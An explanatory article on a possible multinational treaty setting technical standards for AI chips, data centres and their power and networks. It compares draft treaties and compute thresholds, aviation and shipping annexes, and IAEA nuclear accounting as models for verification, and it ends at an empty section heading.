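# A multinational treaty on technical standards for the physical infrastructure of advanced AI

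## What would the treaty cover, and does anything like it exist?

A multinational treaty on technical standards for the physical infrastructure of advanced AI would commit governments to common rules for specialised chips, the factories that make them, the data centres that house them, and the electricity, cooling and networks they depend on. The rules might set out how operators secure a data centre, how they account for the chips inside, and what a foreign inspector may examine. No treaty of this kind exists as of November 2026. Researchers and campaigners have published several drafts since 2023, mostly aimed at preventing a catastrophe from the most powerful systems, but governments have agreed on much less than the drafts propose.

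### The infrastructure and what it does

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Analysts usually measure other hardware in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, that would give the same performance. Operators put thousands of AI chips in one building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how countries could enforce an AI agreement, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents give off about 10 megawatts of heat, enough to need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips exchange data constantly during training, so the network between them limits what they can do together.

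*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a worked example on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It defines "AI hardware" as chips together with their networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment, and separately defines the machines that fabricate, test and package chips. The annotations acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft sets its threshold by combined speed. Its rules apply to any set of chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents if the chips are in the same place, work on a task together, or have links between their chassis above 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection.

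Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers usually start with one long run on a very large body of data (pre-training), then refine the model with further training (post-training). Running a model, or inference, uses the parameters to answer requests without changing them. The same chips can do both training and inference, so an inspector who has counted the chips still does not know what they are computing. This complicates any treaty that restricts training but lets people use existing models.

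### Treaties, standards and declarations

A treaty binds the states that join it, called its parties, under international law, normally once they have ratified it at home. A technical standard is a specification, such as how to measure a chip's speed or test a seal, and is voluntary unless a law, contract or treaty makes it compulsory. A political declaration records what governments intend but creates no legal duty. One example is the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, which the United States and nine partners signed in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

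A standards treaty would combine a binding text with technical specifications, which could be in a separate document. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website includes its numbers in the text for clarity, but according to its commentary, a real treaty would probably leave many of them elsewhere. The commentary cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspection separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Keeping specifications separate would make them easier to update, since a figure for chip speed may need changing every year and few governments want to ratify a treaty that often.

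Verification is how parties find out whether the others are keeping the rules, for example with a power meter that inspectors trust. Enforcement is whatever prevents, stops or penalises a breach, such as a trade sanction. Some devices could do both, such as a chip that reports its activity and stops working without a valid licence.

### Why the proposals start from hardware

A government worried about a dangerous model could not currently inspect the model itself with much confidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, concludes that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are inadequate for proving anything reliably to an outside party. Training data and algorithms are also hard to control, because anyone who has them can copy them.

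Chips are physical objects, so a regulator can count them and, unlike with files, keep them from a buyer. Frontier development requires so many chips, using so much space and power, that a large site is hard to hide. Developers also cannot easily do without chips, since the computation used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

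Very few firms make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the same brief. It also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of comparable scale. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty body could therefore track new chips from a handful of factories to data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, in the worst case, the parties could halt production.

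This argument is good for new chips but weaker for the millions already in use, which factory inspections will not find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, and that control over chips is disputed because some countries already restrict their export. The concentration also may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that the bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes.

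Taiwan's status is a further difficulty, because a treaty that depends on TSMC and includes China must somehow bring Taiwanese factories under its rules. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website cites inspections of Taiwan's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

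### The agreement that does exist

One binding treaty on AI is open for signature, but it has no rules for chips, data centres or the factories behind them. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. A notice from the Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must adopt measures to that end for public authorities, and must address the risks from private companies either by applying the same principles to them or by other suitable means. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the convention does not expressly regulate economic and market aspects of AI.

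The convention's exclusions matter more here than its principles. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large training run is usually research on an unreleased system, and the data centres that most worry rival governments are likely to have some military or intelligence purpose. An infrastructure treaty with the same three exclusions would therefore miss most of what it was meant to cover. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the wording of the convention's principles "so overbroad and fraught with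 caveats" that their enforceability is in doubt.

Even this modest text is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

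Negotiations on military AI have produced less. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly. The forum requires unanimity, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the result was two more years of work on proposals that may be optional.

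### Where the proposals draw the line

Most detailed proposals depend on a compute threshold, the amount of computation or hardware above which a rule applies. The size of a computation is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and the speed of hardware in FLOP/s, the number of operations it can perform per second.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four. Scher and colleagues wrote one of these. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. All four would ban the largest training runs, and three would also supervise smaller runs. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require licences for these smaller runs, while the proposal by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring.

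| Proposal | Ban on training above | Supervision of training above | Ban on hardware above | Supervision of hardware above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

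A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming it runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. Each H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cluster's combined peak is about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent, the cluster delivers 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and needs 2.5 million seconds. At 50 percent, the rate that Scher and colleagues use in their own cost estimates, it would take about 23 days.

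The same cluster would cross the threshold for Scher's ban in under three days but would need almost eight years to reach Miotti and Aguirre's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. An operator with a million H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days.

The conversion also shows how the limits on training size and hardware speed interact. If Miotti's ban on hardware above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s refers to peak speed, the largest legal cluster has about 10,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, that cluster would take eight years to reach the training ban, so the hardware limit would be the main constraint. Aguirre's hardware limit allows ten times as many chips, which would reach his training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in nine or ten months, so both of his limits would restrict training in practice.

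Scher's figure of 16 chips rests on a similar idea, that unmonitored hardware should be too slow for a forbidden run. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the idea holds for the main ban. It holds less well for post-training, because that ban starts at 10²³ FLOP, which the same chips would reach in six months.

The thousandfold spread between the bans comes largely from guesswork about danger. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities, and they chose a low limit because the harm from setting it too high could be enormous. Their limit is below the scale of some models already in public use; they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti (2023) had proposed the same ban at 10²⁴ in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*,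 with regulation from 10²¹. Two years later *A Narrow Path*, with Miotti as first author, raised the limit to 10²⁷. Better algorithms keep increasing what a developer can get from a given amount of computation, which is a reason to lower the limit.

The treaty would also need a standard unit for counting computation. Miotti's 2023 draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total of operations, whichever is higher. AI chips work faster on shorter numbers, so two treaties with the same numerical limit could allow quite different training runs.

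### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their proposal is a fifteen-article treaty to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article I forbids the parties to develop or deploy it, and the rest of the treaty is meant to make their compliance verifiable.

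MIRI's *Summary* outlines the draft's infrastructure rules, which are in Articles V through VII. Article V requires parties to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into facilities under international monitoring. Article VI requires chip factories to accept monitoring or close, and requires approval for sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines. Article VII requires a facility to shut down if inspectors cannot confirm that its chips are not doing forbidden work.

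Article IV allows training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer reports its code, data and expected computation, and if on-site American and Chinese inspectors both approve. The treaty's technical body can pause the run. Article VIII also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, since progress in either would make the thresholds less effective.

An Executive Council governs the agreement. At first it has two members, the United States and China, and it decides unanimously. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips and updates definitions. Its director-general can change a key threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Any party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects. The permitted responses to an attempt at superintelligence range from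 trade restrictions to narrowly targeted military action as a last resort. A party must give twelve months' notice before leaving, and during that time the others can act to ensure that it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence.

Not every draft treaty gives control to two powers. The one on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has a fifteen-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council decides most questions by majority. A council of two can act faster, but every other country would be agreeing to rules that the United States and China could rewrite without them.

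Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, expose some sensitive information through verification, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. In November 2025 they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

A standards treaty could keep the same definitions, register of chips, monitored facilities and inspections, but drop the ceiling on training and the restrictions on research. Companies would continue to build more capable systems, in data centres that met common requirements and that other countries could check. In effect, the supervised band in Article IV would have no upper limit.

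Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous one thinks superhuman AI would be. Anyone who accepts MIRI's premise, that building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, will see that a party to a standards treaty could meet every standard and still build it. Someone who doubts the premise will see a halt as a very large sacrifice for protection against an uncertain risk, but may still want the inspections. Both groups could support some of the same early steps. In MIRI's account of how governments might reach its proposed agreement, the United States and China first track AI hardware at home, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. A standards treaty could include nearly all of those early steps.

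## What would the technical standards require of a data centre?

A treaty's technical specifications usually go in an annex, which a specialist body can amend. Civil aviation and shipping treaties have used annexes this way for decades, so there is good evidence on how fast such rules can change and how well governments follow them.

### How annexes keep rules current

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for international flight. Under Article 90, two-thirds of ICAO's Council can adopt an annex. The annex takes effect within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of member states register disapproval. Changing the convention requires a two-thirds vote of the full Assembly, followed by ratification by at least two-thirds of the members. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and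 recommended practices.

In the ICAO system, a "standard" is a specification that every state must apply for the sake of safety or regularity. A "recommended practice" is desirable, and states undertake only to try to follow it. Under Article 38, a government that cannot or will not comply with a standard may depart from it, but must notify ICAO of the difference between its own rules and the standard. ICAO then tells the other members. The government has sixty days to give notice when a standard is amended.

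Amendments to older shipping conventions usually needed express acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. According to *Conventions*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization, none of the amendments to the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS) that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 gained enough acceptances. The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance, under which most technical amendments count as accepted after a fixed period, normally two years, unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do.

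Tacit acceptance does not cover all of SOLAS. Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life*, still requires express acceptance for changes to the articles and to Chapter I, which covers surveys and certificates. An AI treaty could draw a similar line, with inspectors' rights in the articles and the specification of a power meter in an annex. It could not safely copy the SOLAS rule that lets a party ignore an amendment it objects to, because a standard that China or the United States ignored would be of little use to the other. If a blocking vote were weighted by AI chips instead of tonnage, any country with half of the world's stock would have a veto.

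Both methods are slow for AI. ICAO typically takes two years to get from a proposal to an adopted standard, and SOLAS amendments generally enter into force in 18 to 24 months. If the computation used for frontier training keeps doubling every six months, it will grow sixteenfold in two years. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 paper for its Assembly, proposes putting broad, stable requirements in Annexes and supporting specifications in separate documents, which the Council could change without consulting members. That faster process would suit the test method for a seal. Governments would be warier of delegating changes to a compute threshold, since it determines which of their data centres the treaty covers. The thirty-day limit on emergency changes in MIRI's draft is one possible compromise.

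Aviation's record on compliance is mixed. More than 70 percent of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying their differences from ICAO standards, according to a description of an ICAO manual on GlobalSpec, a site that sells standards. ICAO's 2013 paper found that, in some instances, ICAO took an average of 22 months to publish the differences that states had notified. ICAO also audits national oversight systems, and ICAO (2025) put average effective implementation at 67.71 percent at the end of 2024. States asked to postpone about 30 percent of its separate security audits. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 2,862 findings from safety audits in 2025, against 985 closed. In shipping, the IMO took ten years to audit 168 member states once (IMO, 2026).

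Aviation is also a favourable case, because a country whose aircraft fall short can lose access to foreign airspace. Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft that fails a standard must have the failure written on its certificate, and it cannot fly abroad without the permission of the states it enters. Ships face similar checks in foreign ports. Data centres do not cross borders, so other parties would need another form of pressure, such as refusing to sell chips to the country concerned. An AI treaty would at least have far fewer countries to audit closely, since few have very large clusters.

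### What existing standards are for

Drafters could build on existing standards. ISO/IEC 22237 is an international series on data-centre buildings, power, cooling, cabling and security. TIA-942, from the American Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), covers similar topics and rates sites by how well they withstand failures. ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how an organisation in any industry should manage information security. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* states that no single standard addresses every scenario.

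For AI developers in particular, the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by leading state agencies
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable agencies

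*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the highest security level, SL5. It is an overlay, a set of additions to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The June 2026 update has 43 controls and a target of reaching this level of protection by 2028 or 2029. Work is also under way on a lower level, SL3. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, scheduled a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 at a workshop in July.

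The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the most widely used security standards and concluded that their drafters did not have AI training in mind. It still recommends building on those standards with overlays, because many of their controls work well.

All of these standards protect an operator from outsiders, but a treaty would also have to protect the other parties from the operator, who might hide chips or falsify meter readings. Those parties would want to send inspectors, some of them from the states that an SL5 facility is designed to keep out.

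### Registration and power

Inspectors would use a register of sites to find each data centre and check it against its description. Certification under the existing standards is voluntary and does not create an international register. The closest precedent is an American executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, which required reports from cloud providers with clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second and networks above 100 gigabits per second. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the order evidence that such reporting is practical, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if operators wanted to cheat.

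The treaty would need to specify who must make the declaration, because one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips. The Foundation for American Innovation avoided this problem by limiting its analysis to sites with a single owner and a single tenant. A treaty could put the duty on whoever controls the power supply to the chips, and require chip owners and cloud providers to give that operator the remaining details. Cloud providers already keep much of this information for billing, including chip type and hours of use.

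Separately metered power feeds would let inspectors compare the electricity that reaches the computing halls with the number of chips declared there. They would also let an operator cut power to the chips without stopping the cooling pumps or fire alarms. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but warns that it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives its false-alarm rate. ISO/IEC 22237 already grades sites on how finely they measure energy use. Because operators own those meters, a foreign government would want sealed ones that sign their readings cryptographically, so that the operator could not alter them unnoticed.

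Isolation switches would disconnect the computing halls from power, whereas data-centre engineering usually aims to keep the power on. TIA-942 gives its highest rating to sites that keep running after any single failure, and these sites have duplicate supply routes, batteries and generators. If the only switch were on the grid connection, opening it would just start the generators. The standard would therefore have to require switches between the chips and every source of power. It would also need an inventory of batteries, generators and fuel, so that inspectors know how long the site could run without the grid. Existing standards include no switch whose position another government can confirm.

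### Networks and chips

Chips in separate buildings can train one model together if the connection between them is fast enough. A network standard would require operators to list every link that leaves the site and allow a trusted meter on each. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, management and outside access, and the meters would fit naturally in the access zone. Inspecting traffic between the chips would be much harder. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the volume of traffic inside a training cluster can overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools, and that the network connecting the chips lacks points where anyone could inspect it.

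A cap on the bandwidth of outside links would make it harder to train a model across several sites but would do little to prevent theft. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it out in about 11 minutes over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, the threshold in the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website.

For chip identity, the manufacturer would fix a secret key in each processor. The chip can sign a message with this key to prove which chip it is, and inspectors can check its identity against a registry. Signed firmware is low-level software that the chip runs only if it carries an approved signature. Without the signature check, an operator could load altered firmware that makes the chip report false information.

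Current chips support both ideas, but not well enough for a treaty. *Security Architecture*, a part of the SL5 standard, says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. It adds that commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. An operator evading a treaty would have the chips in its own building for years, with as many engineers as its government could spare. Another weak point is the management controllers that staff use to operate servers remotely, because an attacker who takes one over may be able to spread across the cluster.

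The parties would also have to agree on who approves firmware. China is unlikely to trust firmware because Nvidia has signed it, and the United States is just as unlikely to trust Huawei's signature. Both governments could review the code and record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version, but each company would then have to show its firmware to a rival state.

### Guards, seals and records

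Physical security would protect both the models inside a site and the treaty's own meters and switches. ISO/IEC 22237 and TIA-942 already cover access control and protection against intrusion. The SL5 standard goes much further. Its section on *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* borrows construction rules from American facilities for classified intelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation says that, outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely do enough about emanations, the stray signals from which a nearby listener can reconstruct information. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling systems to later work.

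A treaty could not require SL5 immediately, because the standard's own target is 2028 or 2029. It could require SL3 first and require new buildings to be suitable for a later upgrade. The SL5 standard itself concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because they take years to plan. China would be unlikely to adopt an American intelligence agency's building code, so an annex would have to restate the code's requirements in neutral terms. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, describes an SL5 project with more than 50 contributors from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and national security, but a common standard would also need Chinese engineers.

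Tamper-evident enclosures are cages, racks or boxes that show a trace if someone opens them. With these in place, inspectors could leave the site and tell when they returned whether anyone had touched the chips or meters. Ansari argues that a treaty should aim for tamper evidence rather than tamper-proof hardware, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. The commercial standards are of little use here because they treat the owner's staff as legitimate visitors if they have the right pass. Maintenance would be a constant problem, since technicians at a site with 40,000 chips would have to open enclosures five or six times a day if 5 percent of the chips failed each year. The standard must therefore specify who may break a seal, how cameras record the work, and how the operator accounts for the old chip.

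The standards would also need to cover records, because a seal or meter is of little use without a history of its readings. ISO/IEC 27001 already requires organisations to document their controls and manage incidents. But there are no shared terms for the most important AI incidents, such as the theft of a model or sabotage of a training run, so two countries could report the same event differently or not at all. A treaty would have to define these events and set deadlines for reporting them. Even then, countries might not fully implement the rules. In ICAO's aviation safety audits, accident and incident investigation had the lowest effective implementation of any area, at 56.05 percent.

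### Would a treaty freeze today's technology?

Negotiators could spend years writing rules for equipment that is obsolete by the time the rules take effect. How serious this risk is depends largely on whether the annex contains design standards or performance standards. A design standard specifies how to build something, such as a particular make of switch in a particular place. A performance standard specifies a result, for instance that the operator can disconnect every computing hall within a minute and another party can confirm it. Engineers can meet a performance standard with equipment invented after the treaty is signed.

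ICAO has moved towards performance standards, but its 2013 paper found them harder to interpret because they do not prescribe how to comply. This would be a bigger problem between rivals, because each side would suspect the other of choosing the most convenient reading, and inspectors would have to judge an unfamiliar device at every site. Design standards would therefore suit seals, meters and switches better. Both sides could take samples apart, agree on a model and use it everywhere. Keeping the same power meter design for ten years would do very little harm.

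The objection is stronger for chips and networks. An annex that defined AI hardware by today's chips or cable speeds would miss new designs. Ansari lists more efficient algorithms and training spread across many sites among the main threats to any rule based on computing power. Performance standards help only if somebody keeps revising the numbers. Some useful devices, such as on-chip meters that count computation, do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop these meters and four more years to deploy them widely. An annex could set a date for such a device, but ICAO (2022) warned that deadlines states cannot meet undermine the value of a standard.

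The annex would need deadlines for refitting existing data centres, because rules on power feeds and isolation switches that covered only new construction would exempt every large data centre now standing. Some treaties contain similar exemptions. SOLAS amendments on a ship's structure normally apply only to ships built afterwards, and the Chicago Convention exempts aircraft types whose prototypes are submitted for certification within three years of a new airworthiness standard. Such an exemption might do little harm for AI chips, as operators replace hardware every two or three years, according to C40 Cities' *The Global Urban Data Centres Pact*, but buildings last much longer.

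### Efficiency and the environment

Data centres also raise questions about electricity, water and carbon emissions. *Parallel Visions, Shared Pressures* (Miller, Giraud-Reeves et al., 2025), a proposal published by the American think tank Third Way, lists high international standards for data-centre efficiency as its first recommendation. It also recommends stricter standards for virtual power purchase agreements, contracts through which companies support renewable generation without receiving the electricity directly.

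Cities have already made a loose joint commitment. On 23 June 2026 the C40 network of large cities launched the Global Urban Data Centres Pact. C40 Cities' *Mayors from around the world unite* (2026) gives the number of mayors as 41 but lists 42 cities, none of them in China. The pact calls for data centres that fit into city planning, use resources efficiently, answer to local communities and share their economic benefits. Signatories commit only to "putting forward a vision" of such data centres. Many new data centres are going to rural areas with cheap land, as Deccan Chronicle's *40 Mayors Worldwide Approve Pact on Data Centre Growth* reports, and city mayors have no authority there.

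Local rules are more specific. Amsterdam requires data centres to publish quarterly figures for energy consumption, solar output, residual heat and water efficiency. Phoenix requires projects that use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day to recycle 30 percent of it. Common international measures may come from the private sector. Nine building and finance organisations formed a coalition to write benchmarks for green AI data centres, according to GBCA's *World’s leading building and climate organisations launch coalition* (2026).

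A treaty could put environmental standards in a separate, optional annex. A government that dislikes international climate rules could then accept inspections anyway, and a dispute over water would not delay a standard for seals. The environmental and security annexes could share some data, since heat and water figures provide another check on a site's power use. However, environmental figures are useful to the public, while much of a security declaration would have to stay confidential.

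### A specimen declaration

Consider an imaginary site with a maximum draw of 100 megawatts and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose it has 40,000 newer chips, each as fast as 2.5 H100s, in 5,000 servers of eight. The declaration might look like this:

| Field | Specimen entry | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible parties | Building owner, operator, chip owner and main tenants | Company records and contracts |
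| Location | Coordinates, site plan, 20 computing halls | Satellite images, site visit |
| AI chips | 40,000, with model and serial number | Count, signed chip identities |
| Combined peak speed | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers | Manufacturer's figures, test on a sample |
| Power | 80 MW for computing, 20 MW for cooling and other uses | Sealed meters on separate feeds |
| Backup | Batteries for 10 minutes, generators with fuel for 48 hours | Inspection, fuel deliveries |
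| Isolation | 20 switches, one per hall, after all power sources | Witnessed test |
| External network | Four links of 100 gigabits per second | Cable survey, sealed meters |
| Firmware | Approved version and its fingerprint | Signed report from a sample of chips |
| Security | SL3, with a dated plan for upgrades | Independent audit |
| Seals | Number and position of each seal | Inspection, camera records |
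| Changes and incidents | Chips moved or replaced, broken seals, thefts | Comparison with seals and stock |

The entry for speed must specify the number format. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which puts the site 1 percent below the revoked American reporting threshold of 10²⁰. The same chips are twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the site is then well above the threshold. At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, the site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, in about seven hours.

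Even a single server moved to another building would exceed the 16-chip threshold in the same proposal, because it holds the equivalent of 20 H100s. The operator would have to report transfers by serial number, since they might not show up in a quarterly total.

A saboteur could also use the declaration to find the switches and generators. ICAO's 2013 paper favoured making states' differences more widely available, except for the annex on security. An AI treaty could make a site's existence and approximate size public and let only inspectors see the rest.

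At full load the site would consume 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, more than 600 times the average daily consumption of training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Consumption on that scale is hard to hide, but it is poor evidence of the exact number of chips inside. The 80 megawatts for computing would supply 40,000 chips at two kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server, storage and network. If inspectors could predict consumption only to within 10 percent, the operator could add 4,000 chips without raising suspicion. Those chips would equal 10,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

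## How have nuclear agreements checked compliance?

Nuclear inspectors have spent more than fifty years comparing governments' declarations with what they find on site. The IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium, mainly in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia instead counted each other's missiles and bombers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most detailed comparison with AI, and the research was done mainly under contract to OpenAI. Its conclusions are cautiously optimistic, though the nuclear record includes several failures.

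### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. They must also accept the IAEA's verification measures, called "safeguards". These focus on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb.

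The process starts with declarations. A government reports nearly every facility that holds nuclear material and gives the IAEA its design, which inspectors compare with the actual building during and after construction. The operator divides the plant into accounting areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals the operator measures the whole stock, and inspectors check the result against the books:

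unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Receipts here include any material produced on site, such as plutonium formed in a reactor. If a store opens with 500 kg, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should hold 520 kg. If inspectors find 515 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether a discrepancy is suspicious depends on the type of plant. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* says there should be none where the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies. Any discrepancy there calls for an investigation. In plants that process powders and liquids, some discrepancy is normal because measurements are imprecise. The expected uncertainty ranges from 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant to 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel.

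At a plant that separates 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes, a standard error of 1 percent is 8 kg, the amount the IAEA associates with one weapon. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they have a 90 percent chance of detecting a theft only when about 23 kg or more is missing. The IAEA therefore cannot rely on accounting records alone at such a plant.

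The 8 kg figure is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, and it aims to detect a diversion in about that time. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary and apply to countries that the agency has not concluded are free of undeclared nuclear activity.

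| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
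| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. The 25 kg refers to the isotope alone, so at 60 percent enrichment a significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium.

These figures are compromises. Baker reports critics' claims that a bomb could need only an eighth to a half as much material, and that modern enrichment is too fast for the inspection schedule. The one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days the agency allows for working with metal, although a state would still have to move the material and assemble the weapon.

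Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. If a container's seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody approached it, the last measurement is still valid. The seals have identifying features that are hard to copy, and the cameras have tamper-evident housings. The IAEA treats a broken seal as an anomaly that it must resolve, although the break does not prove theft.

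During routine inspections, inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They quickly check many containers to find large thefts, and precisely measure a random selection to find small amounts missing from many containers. Some visits are at random times, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. The host can send escorts but may not interfere.

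When the figures do not add up, the agency asks for an explanation, measures again or requests wider access. If it cannot verify that a state complied, it can report a serious case to the UN Security Council without proving that the state diverted anything. Governments then decide what to do, and the NPT sets no penalties. According to Baker, the agency's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

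### What Iraq's secret programme changed

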